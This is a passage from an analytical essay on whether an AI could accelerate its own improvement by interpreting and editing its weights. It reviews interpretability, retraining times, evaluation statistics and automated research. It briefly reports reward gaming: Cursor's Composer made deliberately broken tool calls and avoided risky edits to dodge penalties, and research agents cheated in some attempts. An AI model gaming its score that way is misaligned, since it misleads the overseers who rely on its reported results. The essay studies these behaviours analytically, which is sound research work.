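2. Simplify its weights, using transformations that leave its behaviour unchanged.
3. Look for a pattern in the hidden states that would let them stand for bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for short formulas that give each new state and output, and write them out as Python.

The third stage is easiest to see when the hidden state is a single number. Suppose it only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the network is storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 with 0.2 added.

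For binary addition, the hidden states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer digit and the carry. The extracted program adds column by column and carries, as children learn to do. Michaud and colleagues then used verification software to prove that it adds any binary numbers correctly. Being able to replace a test with a proof is a big advantage of code. The simplifying stage also mattered, because without it the program for adding up the last five numbers was full of constants such as 198 and 483. The simplified program stored the last five numbers and summed them.

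MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had dropped every task that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in the other 30 the network had learned the task but MIPS failed to extract a program. In some, the hidden states were too noisy, and a few wrong entries in the table of states were enough to make the search for a formula fail. In others, such as finding the most common number so far, the network used continuous quantities instead of bits or whole numbers. MIPS recovered addition in binary but not in bases 3 to 7. Michaud and colleagues say that many of the failures were near misses, but the networks were tiny, and none of the successful ones needed a hidden state of more than 81 numbers.

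Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time, as examples of inputs and outputs. It wrote correct programs for 30 of them without looking inside any network, though MIPS solved 13 that it didn't. A current model would probably do much better. If an AI can write a program from a description or a few examples, it has no reason to extract the program from a network. Extraction is worthwhile when a network has found an algorithm that nobody knows, and Michaud and colleagues hope extraction will eventually discover some. But they wrote these tasks themselves, and most were simple operations with familiar solutions.

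Transformers are harder to translate into code because of superposition. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by designing a transformer that is easy to translate. Each part writes its output to a separate slot instead of adding it to a shared vector, each attention head learns to copy from a single position, and each small MLP usually works on two numbers. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks. Accuracy was 2% on one of the others, predicting motion in a magnetic field.

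Zhang and colleagues gave up some of the transformer's power to make it readable, and tested only small models. An existing language model would first have to train a new version of itself, as with OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers.

### Ten-digit addition

A contest called AdderBoard compares hand-set weights with trained ones directly. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who runs it, asks for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test pairs. The model has to write its answer one token at a time, and the surrounding code can't contain anything specific to addition. Entrants can set the weights by hand or train them with any general-purpose method. These were the main results as of April 2026:

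| Entry | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First trained entry, by the coding agent Claude Code | 6,080 | 100% |
| Trained entry by another coding agent, Codex | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Smallest trained entry | 62 | 100% |
| Smallest hand-set entry | 10 | 100% |

Papailiopoulos says the gap between 10 and 62 arises because hand-set weights only have to work, while trained weights must also be reachable by gradient descent. This supports RicG's view that a designer can find solutions that training misses.

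The gap is less impressive than it looks, though. Under the rules, a repeated weight counts once and fixed position encodings don't count, so entrants can move part of the method into the architecture. One hand-set entry with 36 weights gets its powers of ten from a built-in attention bias with a slope of log(10). Trained entries also shrank by a factor of nearly 100 as people found better architectures and training recipes, so most of the original gap came from poor recipes rather than a limit on what training can find. The contestants also already knew how to add, so nobody had to interpret a trained adder to build a smaller one.

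### The possible saving

An AI that replaced its own arithmetic with code could, in theory, save an enormous amount of computation. A dense language model uses every weight for every token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations per token. The sum of two ten-digit numbers can have eleven digits. If each digit is a separate token, writing that sum takes the model about 2.2 trillion operations. An ordinary processor can add the two numbers with one instruction.

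But very little of that work is addition. The model also has to recognise that the text asks for a sum, keep track of the context and put the answer in the right form, and it would still have to do all this if code did the adding. If code takes over a share p of the model's operations and itself costs nothing, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

Replacing 1% of the operations with code makes the model about 1% faster. Code would have to replace half of the operations to double the model's speed, and 90% to make it ten times faster.

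The model can already use a calculator. It writes the two numbers in a form that another program recognises, and that program returns the exact sum. If the request is 25 tokens long, it takes 5 trillion operations, which is more than writing the answer directly. A built-in adder would avoid this extra computation, and the model could use it in the middle of its reasoning without writing anything. These advantages are small compared with the trillion-to-one ratio, since the calculator already makes the answer reliable. An AI that can write code can also make other tools for itself, which requires no knowledge of its weights.

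### How language models do arithmetic

Rewriting would be more useful if networks contained compact algorithms that someone could extract and improve. Arithmetic seems like a good place to look for one, because short algorithms for it exist. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) looked in four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, and found a large collection of crude rules instead.

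To find which parts of the network affected the answer, they gave it prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of one part at a time with those from a different prompt. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the smaller Llama 3's performance, by a measure similar to the share of loss recovered. Most of the computation happened in the MLPs in the second half of the network, where about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to get the answers right.

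Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, or to a result with a certain remainder. The number 158 gets the highest score because it fits more of these patterns than its neighbours do, although no single neuron identifies it as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a type of rule.

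They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The remaining rules still gave the right answer most of the time, as we'd expect if many of them overlap. In another model, Pythia, accuracy fell close to zero when they switched off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each sum. Earlier work had found that models add using periodic patterns called Fourier features, which Nikankin and colleagues regard as one part of a larger mixture.

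All four models treat a number such as 226 as a single token. Column-by-column addition requires separate digits, so a model that reads digits one at a time might learn something closer to the usual algorithm. The experiments also covered only answers that the models gave without writing out any working.

This finding slightly strengthens the case for rewriting the arithmetic parts of a network, because a designer could replace the whole collection of rules with an exact adder. But the adder would again come from a textbook, and the explanation of the network would only show where to connect it.

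Most of what language models do has no textbook algorithm. If a model judges an argument by combining thousands of overlapping rules, then an accurate translation into code will contain those same rules, along with numbers for how much each one counts. That code could be as long as the weights it replaced and no easier to improve. Nobody knows how much of a language model is like this. Nikankin and colleagues suggest only that the finding could apply to other kinds of reasoning.

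A rough estimate from their figures is that a built-in adder would save 0.5% of the model's weights. The neurons for one operation make up about 1.5% of the MLPs in half of the layers, and MLPs hold about two-thirds of the weights. Building in all four arithmetic operations would save at most 2%. Even these savings assume that the neurons do nothing else, which is unlikely.

### Replacing attention with Python

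Attention may be easier to rewrite than MLPs, because some heads follow very simple patterns, such as always attending to the previous token. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recorded where each head attends in a set of simple stories. They showed a summary of these records to another language model and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the head's attention pattern from the text alone. For about $150, they built a library of 1,664 programs for four models, one per head, then assigned each head the program in the library that fitted it best.

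They scored the fit by overlap. At each position they took the smaller of the real and predicted attention shares, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head splits its attention 0.7 and 0.3 between two tokens, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. Many heads scored below 60%.

The researchers then replaced the attention patterns of the best-fitting heads with programs and ran the models. Replacing a quarter of the heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held up until they had replaced 30 to 40% of the heads.

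A good part of this apparent success came from replacing heads that the models could have done without. Deleting the same heads did about as well on those questions, up to roughly a third of the heads in TinyLlama and half in GPT-2. Many of the programs simply attend to the first token, the usual default for a head with no match. Programs did preserve text prediction better than deletion, and in GPT-2 and the largest model, Llama-3B, they did so at every level tested. The choice of program also mattered a great deal, since replacing only 5 to 10% of the heads with programs from the wrong category raised perplexity more than tenfold.

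Hayes and colleagues wanted to explain the heads, not speed them up, and they report no running times. Some of the programs use software that analyses grammar, which could easily be slower than the matrix multiplications it replaces.

### Which parts could become code

In a standard transformer layer whose running vector has d entries, attention uses four matrices of d² weights each. The two MLP matrices have 4d² each, which makes 12d² in all. For short texts, a part's share of the weights is close to its share of the computation:

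| Part of the layer | What code might replace | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys, which determine where a head attends | Simple patterns, such as attending to the previous token | 17% |
| Values and outputs, which determine what a head copies | Possibly plain copying | 17% |
| MLPs | Exact calculations, and perhaps the lookup of facts | 67% |

Hayes and colleagues' programs replace only the query and key computations. If running the programs took no computation, using them for a quarter of the heads would remove about 4% of the model's computation, and using them for 40% would remove about 7%. The saving grows with longer texts, because a head compares each token with every earlier one. In a model with d = 10,000, comparing tokens and mixing their values takes as much computation as all the weights combined once the text reaches about 60,000 tokens. A head that uses only the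 previous token could skip nearly all of its share of this work.

A large saving in compute would have to come from the MLPs. They seem to store much of a model's knowledge, and no short program can generate the birthplaces of a million people. But a long program can still run quickly. Finding one entry in a sorted list of a billion takes about 30 comparisons, whereas a dense MLP uses all of its weights for every token, including those that store unrelated facts. An AI that moved its factual knowledge into a table might therefore run much faster, even though the table would be huge.

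Choosing the right table entry would probably still take a trained network, however, because the text might refer to the Space Needle by name, as "the tower in the photo" or only as "it". A model can also look facts up in an outside database, so the extra benefit of an internal table would be speed. The AI could safely remove the original weights only if it knew what else they do.

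## Testing an edit, and the length of the whole cycle

Changing a network's weights, or swapping part of it for code, takes almost no time. An AI that improves itself this way still has to study its network, work out a change and check the result, so the time for one improvement is

T = reading + design + application + testing

Reading means producing the explanation, and application means getting the change into a working model. Application requires a full training run for a new architecture, but might take a day for a direct edit.

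If reading and design together take 30 days, retraining takes 90 and testing takes 14, the whole cycle takes 134 days. Replacing retraining with a one-day edit would cut the cycle to 45 days, about a third as long. Making the edit instantaneous would save only one more day.

How much time an edit saves depends on the other steps in the cycle. If AI researchers cut reading and design from 30 days to 3, a redesign takes 107 days and an edit takes 18, so editing is about six times faster. But an edit also requires a much better explanation than a redesign does. If reading and design still take 30 days and that explanation takes an extra 90, the edit takes 135 days and saves no time.

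Developers can also design one model while the previous one trains, so a new model could appear every 90 days instead of every 134. Edits are harder to overlap, because each one changes the network that the next one modifies. Overlapping design and training therefore reduces the speed advantage of editing to a factor of two. A single training run can also include dozens of improvements, so three edits in the time of one retraining are worth having only if the edits are big enough.

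### How long frontier training takes

A training run for a leading model took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. If that trend continued, a run would take about five months by late 2026, and the one-day edit in the example would be more than four times faster than retraining.

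Training time probably won't keep growing like this. If a model has to be ready by a certain date, a longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and worse algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold, which together make 4.05. A run of T years then achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

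T / 4.05ᵀ

This is highest when T is 1/ln(4.05) years, or about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's central estimate of the longest sensible run. Epoch expects frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027.

Faster progress would shorten the optimal training run. If algorithms improved ten times as quickly, the same formula would give about a month. Developers in a rapid acceleration would therefore have good reason to shorten training anyway, so editing would save them less time.

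### Retraining and acceleration

In Forethought's note, the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether retraining would prevent a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems have taken over AI research and improve AI software faster and faster. Davidson calls the note rough and isn't very confident in its conclusions. Its two estimates of how much retraining matters differ a lot.

The first is a simple theoretical argument. Davidson's central guess is that software has to double in quality five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as two or above ten. With retraining, the pace of the whole cycle doubles only if training time also halves. Developers can halve it by using one doubling in training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. That makes six doublings instead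 of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very aggressive scenario where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so acceleration takes about twice as long. This assumes developers can spread training over enough chips to shorten it.

The second estimate comes from a toy model that starts just after someone has trained an AI able to do all AI research. That first training run took 100 days. In the version without retraining, all the computing power goes into finding better algorithms, which improve the AI the moment it finds them. In the version with retraining, half the computing power goes into further training, and the AI improves only as this training accumulates. Davidson measured how long each version takes to reach infinite capability. (Real progress would hit some limit first.) He then repeated the exercise with a first run of 30 days:

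| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day first run | Months with retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The middle row gives Davidson's main comparison, 5 months against 16. Retraining adds far more time in the toy model than in the theoretical argument because the model starts with a long training run when research is already about ten times faster than today. Sixty days later, the AI's total effective training is only 1.6 times what it was at the start, since new training adds to an already very large total. In the theoretical argument, developers have been shortening their runs all along. Shortening the toy model's first run to 30 days brings its result closer to the theoretical one. So retraining matters much more if AI takes over research suddenly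 than if it does so gradually.

The 5-month figure also overstates how fast editing would be. It assumes that the AI can add every discovery to its existing network immediately, with no reading or testing. Davidson thought this was appropriate for things like better prompting and tool use, and perhaps fine-tuning, but he didn't consider edits based on interpretability. The 16-month version keeps training the same AI rather than retraining from scratch, and some of its delay comes from splitting the computing power in two.

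Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the first estimate into a larger simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Adding the extra doubling for retraining changed their headline probabilities by at most two percentage points, which is very small compared with their uncertainty about everything else.

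### Post-training is already fast

Editing also has to beat post-training, which took about nine days for Olmo 3. If the 90 days in the first example are replaced with nine, the cycle takes 53 days, compared with 45 with an edit, so editing is only 18% faster.

Even the fictional company in *AI 2027* gets most of its speed this way. In January 2027 it trains Agent-2 almost continuously by reinforcement learning, with new weights every day. By June it makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month, and it has decided against new giant training runs because computing power is scarce.

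Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already runs a modest version of this loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company updates its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the weights and tests the new version for any serious loss of ability before releasing it. By Cursor's figures, this made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. These gains are small, but Cursor didn't need to explain the network to get them. Cursor also reports a substantial improvement from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5, both built on the same pretrained model.

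Post-training does need a score, and the model can learn to exploit it. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the penalty. Later it began to ask users questions instead of attempting risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed this second problem only because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code. An AI that kept whichever changes to its weights scored best could go wrong in the same way, however well it understood the weights.

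Editing might still make changes that gradient descent can't, or changes for which nobody has a score or examples to train on. But if post-training takes only hours or days, avoiding the training run saves little time. An explanation could save more time if it reduced the need for testing.

### Detecting a small gain

Test results are noisy because they depend on which tasks the test includes. To compare two models on separate sets of tasks, a tester needs roughly

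n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

tasks for each model, where p is the average success rate and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The two numbers in brackets are the usual values for those two percentages.)

Detecting an edit that raises success from 70% to 80% takes 300 tasks per model, while detecting one that raises it from 70% to 71% takes about 33,000. A gain one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many tasks to detect, which is a problem for an AI improving itself through many small edits.

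This testing mostly takes computing power rather than time. If each task takes an hour, a thousand copies of the model can finish 33,000 of them in 33 hours. But no number of copies can complete a month-long research project in a day, and research is the ability that matters most for self-improvement. An AI could test edits on shorter tasks instead, but it might then select edits that help only with those tasks.

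Giving both models the same tasks reduces the noise, because hard tasks are then hard for both. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, the variance of the difference becomes

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the last term grows as the two models succeed and fail on the same tasks. Suppose an edit fixes 2% of tasks, breaks 1% and leaves the rest alone. The tester can then detect the one-point gain with about 2,300 tasks instead of 33,000. An edited model should usually be much more like the original than a retrained one would be, so this is a real advantage of editing, although light post-training shares it.

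The figure of 2,300 assumes that each model always gives the same result on a given task, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. This adds noise, which a tester can reduce by averaging several answers to each question. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) allows for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the margins of error in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so some published gains of a point or two may be due to chance.

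False alarms also matter more when an AI tries many edits. Suppose it tests 1,000 candidates, of which ten help and the rest do nothing. With the test above, it would accept about eight of the helpful edits, but also about 25 useless ones that looked like improvements by luck, so about three-quarters of the accepted edits would be useless. If the AI understood itself well enough that half of its candidates helped, it would accept about 400 helpful edits and only 12 or 13 useless ones. Such understanding can therefore make testing more productive even if it is far from good enough to replace testing.

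### Small harms over many edits

Each edit can also damage abilities that it wasn't meant to touch. If every edit preserves 99.9% of the model's other abilities and the losses are independent, the share left after 1,000 edits is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The model loses nearly two-thirds of its other abilities, though no single edit does visible harm. For the model to keep 90% of them, each edit would have to preserve about 99.99%.

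A loss of 0.1% from a single edit is almost impossible to detect. It would lower a 70% success rate to 69.93%, and detecting that on separate sets of tasks would take nearly 7 million tasks per model. The AI could instead test after every hundred edits, when the rate would have dropped to about 63% and 800 tasks per model would be enough. But if the harm is spread evenly over the hundred edits, there is no single bad edit to undo, and undoing all of them loses their gains.

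Real losses needn't be independent or equal. Later edits might repair earlier damage, or a network might keep working through many small changes and then fail suddenly, as some models did after thousands of factual edits. A developer could also repair the damage with occasional post-training, but that would use up some of the time that editing saved.

### Proving that an edit works

In the best case, mature interpretability would let an AI prove that an edit works before making it, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried something less ambitious in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

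Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to, so the model usually picks the largest number.

There are about 17 million possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, with no explanation needed. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs that take less computation:

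| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Use the structure of the network to check fewer cases | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of what the head does | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The second proof uses the fact that if one of these one-layer networks is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. The proof therefore takes about four million times less compute than running every input, and the guarantee drops by less than five points. The third proof treats many similar cases together and assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. It takes 16 times less compute than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker. Across the models, the guarantees were tighter where the explanation matched the network more closely, which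 is encouraging for mature interpretability.

A guarantee like the second one still couldn't confirm a small improvement. Suppose an edit raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 71%. A proof whose lower bound is about 95% of the true accuracy would show only that the new accuracy is at least 67.7%, which doesn't rule out that the edit made the model worse.

Larger networks make this harder, because a proof has to allow for small unexplained errors adding up in the worst way. If a hundred errors of size 1 point in random directions, they typically add up to about 10, but without information about their directions, a proof must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst case for the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such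 errors don't build up.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification software to find circuits in image models that provably agree with the full network over a continuous range of inputs. This is stronger than agreement on a sample, but it checks an explanation of the network rather than an improvement to it. Proving an improvement also requires a formal definition of success. Such a definition is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for good research.

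### Predicting without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is looking for estimates instead of guarantees. An estimate can assume that unexplained errors mostly cancel out unless something suggests otherwise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how using a network's structure could work better than only running the network. Suppose a failure happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of failure is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need around 10¹⁸ runs to see it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

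ARC has made this work for networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running the network. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer changes it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It was often slower in practice, since the researchers hadn't tuned it for real hardware. It did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N test runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. A tester who ran the network N times would probably never see such an event.

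*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that a method of this kind can match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour, if it also has information about how training produced the weights. If the conjecture is right, an AI could in principle replace much of its testing with calculation. But the current method depends on the weights being random, and a random network has no abilities for an AI to improve. Training creates structure that the method doesn't track.

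For a trained network, the estimate would also need an explanation as input. ARC expects that the explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read. It also conjectures that finding the explanation would take at most a constant factor longer than training. For a model that took 90 days to train, finding it could take about another 90 days, which would cancel out the whole saving in the first example. ARC hopes to avoid this delay by building the explanation during training and updating it slightly each time the weights change. An AI could then also update it after each edit instead of starting again, but ARC expects this to be much harder than the work on random networks.

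## An AI that interprets itself, and whether the gains compound

In 2025, people still needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind one short prompt. An AI that improved itself by editing its network would need explanations much faster, so it would have to produce them itself. AI systems already do some of this work, though they make a lot of mistakes.

### From labels to experiments

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the simplest kind of explanation, a label for a single neuron. Their method has three steps:

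1. GPT-4 reads texts marked with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 uses only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text.
3. The researchers score the description by how well the predictions correlate with the real activations.

If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the predicted activations are 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.97, even though the description missed the last token. OpenAI published descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2. Most scored poorly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. The method also never changes the neuron, so even a perfect score can't show that the network uses it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) added a test of whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model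 handles the concept.

Newer systems run such experiments themselves. A language model looks at a component's activations, guesses what the component does, writes code to test the guess by interfering with the component, and guesses again if the result contradicts it. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, so the right explanations were known in advance. They told the agent which components made up each circuit and asked it to work out what each component did. They also tried three of the language models on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3.

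| Model running the agent | Type of component right | Purpose of circuit right | Llama 3 components right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | not tested |

The first column makes the agents look slightly better than they were, because there were only five types of component and always guessing the most common one would have scored 44%. The stronger models usually made sensible guesses but had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. On Llama 3, Gemini often mistook signals that were only correlated with the answer for causes of it.

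Stronger models have come out since and may well do better. But an edit can depend on every part of a circuit, so moderate error rates are a serious problem. If an agent explains each component correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets every part of a ten-component circuit right only about 11% of the time.

Even measuring the error rate is hard outside such purpose-built networks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's explanations of six known circuits with those published by human experts. The agent looked competitive, but its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, had memorised at least one of the published answers, down to the numbers of the individual heads. The agent also did no better than the same model reading a fixed set of results once, without designing any experiments.

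The experts' answers weren't always reliable either. They had labelled one head a previous-token head, but across 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the agent's groupings of heads were better than random but on average worse than the experts' in all five circuits tested. An AI studying its own network could use a test like this on circuits that no expert has analysed.

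### Models that describe activations

Researchers can also train a language model, called an activation oracle, to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), activations from every layer of one model go into the matching layers of the oracle, which needs only light fine-tuning on about 288,000 examples. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own activations this way, and reported that the oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests.

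Anthropic's natural language autoencoders work like sparse autoencoders, except that they encode activations as English text. One model writes a description of an activation vector, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this removes the need to label features afterwards.

The descriptions are easy to read, but they can be wrong. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that they can omit information or add plausible details that the activations don't support. Oracles also tend to answer even when their confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to sample several answers and keep only those that mostly agree.

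A more basic worry is that the describing model may be guessing from context. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that a model can solve the existing benchmarks from the conversation transcript, without any activations. The same work found that describing models often report their own knowledge instead of the other model's.

An experiment in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that the descriptions aren't only guesses from the text. Researchers fine-tuned copies of four models to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The rate was nearly as high at positions where the text was identical for all three words, so the text couldn't have revealed the word.

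These methods have the same limitation for self-improvement as the Jacobian lens. An AI could use them to learn what it was representing, but it would still need to experiment on the weights to find out how to improve them.

### What automated researchers have done

An AI improving itself would also have to propose changes, try them and learn from the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, is good evidence that AI systems can do this when there is a clear score. In the study, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score. The agents then shared their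 findings and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark they had never seen. On the seven faults for which human researchers had also proposed methods, the agents did better than the best human proposal after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair, because the researchers had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas.

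Interpretability contributed, but it's hard to tell how much. About 24% of the 1,601 proposed methods used steering. For jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to a direction in the activations that influences whether the model refuses.

The best evidence comes from sycophancy, where the researchers restricted what some teams could do:

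| What the agents could use | Share of the gap to a perfect score closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on any data they built | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

Most methods in the unrestricted run used steering, typically to push a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then train the original to imitate that copy. Steering may therefore explain much of the last 7.7 points, though the restricted teams also lacked several other techniques. Each figure comes from a single run, and in a related experiment on the same fault, repeated runs differed by more than the gaps between set-ups, even though some of those gaps exceeded 7.7 points. Steering also requires only a direction that works, which is far less than an explanation of the network.

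Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. Here Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and its winning solution was about 2,400 examples made from templates and public datasets. This ordinary post-training made the model better behaved rather than better at research.

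All of this work had benchmarks, yet 2.4% of the agents' attempts still involved cheating, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. For an explanation of a large network, there is no known correct answer to check against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on hard-to-supervise tasks can look convincing yet contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. An AI that explained its own network could make such errors, and its later edits would build on them.

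### Can a network hold a model of itself?

One commenter on RicG's 2023 post objected that explaining a network would always take a larger network. Space does look like a problem, because a network with 100 billion two-byte weights takes up 200 gigabytes. Its activations can't hold all of that at once, let alone an explanation of it.

But the AI can keep its weights and notes in files and load only the part it is working on, as a compiler can process its own source code, so it doesn't have to hold the whole explanation in its activations. Many copies can also share the work. If a model has 100 layers with 100 attention heads each, 10,000 copies could study one head apiece. The agents that Khan and Haklay's teams built already work on one component at a time.

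A model doesn't always have to be larger than the network it interprets. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a model with 4 billion weights described the activations of larger models better than describers matched to those models did. However, describing an activation is much easier than explaining a whole network.

Putting the parts back together is a more serious difficulty. Ten thousand heads form about 50 million pairs, not counting the MLPs or interactions among three or more parts. If the heads in most pairs barely affect each other, the AI can ignore those pairs, but it first has to find out which ones matter. Combining explanations can also multiply their errors, as it did with the three claims about the induction head. Working part by part answers the objection about space, but it doesn't guarantee an explanation good enough to predict what an edit will do to the whole network.

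### The complexity brake

If an AI can explain and edit itself well enough to make one improvement, whether later improvements come faster depends partly on how hard they are to make. Each generation of AI could be more intelligent than the last, as Good imagined, and still take longer to arrive.

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made an argument of this kind against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a technological singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that one way to get the software is a detailed scientific understanding of the brain. They expected that understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argued that the brain's structure gets harder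 to understand as scientists learn more about it, because closer study keeps revealing more variation.

Something similar has happened in interpretability. When researchers tested the standard account of the induction head, they had to add several more routes to explain most of the head's effect.

Kurzweil complained in his reply, reprinted in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), that his 2005 book had made arguments Allen didn't address. He held that technologies such as computer chips improve exponentially, and that even the rate of growth rises. If so, better tools could outrun the growing difficulty. He also argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because the genome that specifies it is fairly small and the same patterns recur throughout the brain.

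That last argument doesn't apply well to language models. Developers already have the short description, the training code. But an AI trying to edit itself has to understand the weights, and a short training program can produce a very complicated network.

### The condition for acceleration

Kurzweil and Allen disagreed about which grows faster, the power of research or the difficulty of the problem. Let S be the speed at which an AI does research, and D the amount of work the next improvement takes, including the work of explaining the network. Round n of self-improvement then takes

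tₙ = Dₙ / Sₙ

and the next round is shorter only if

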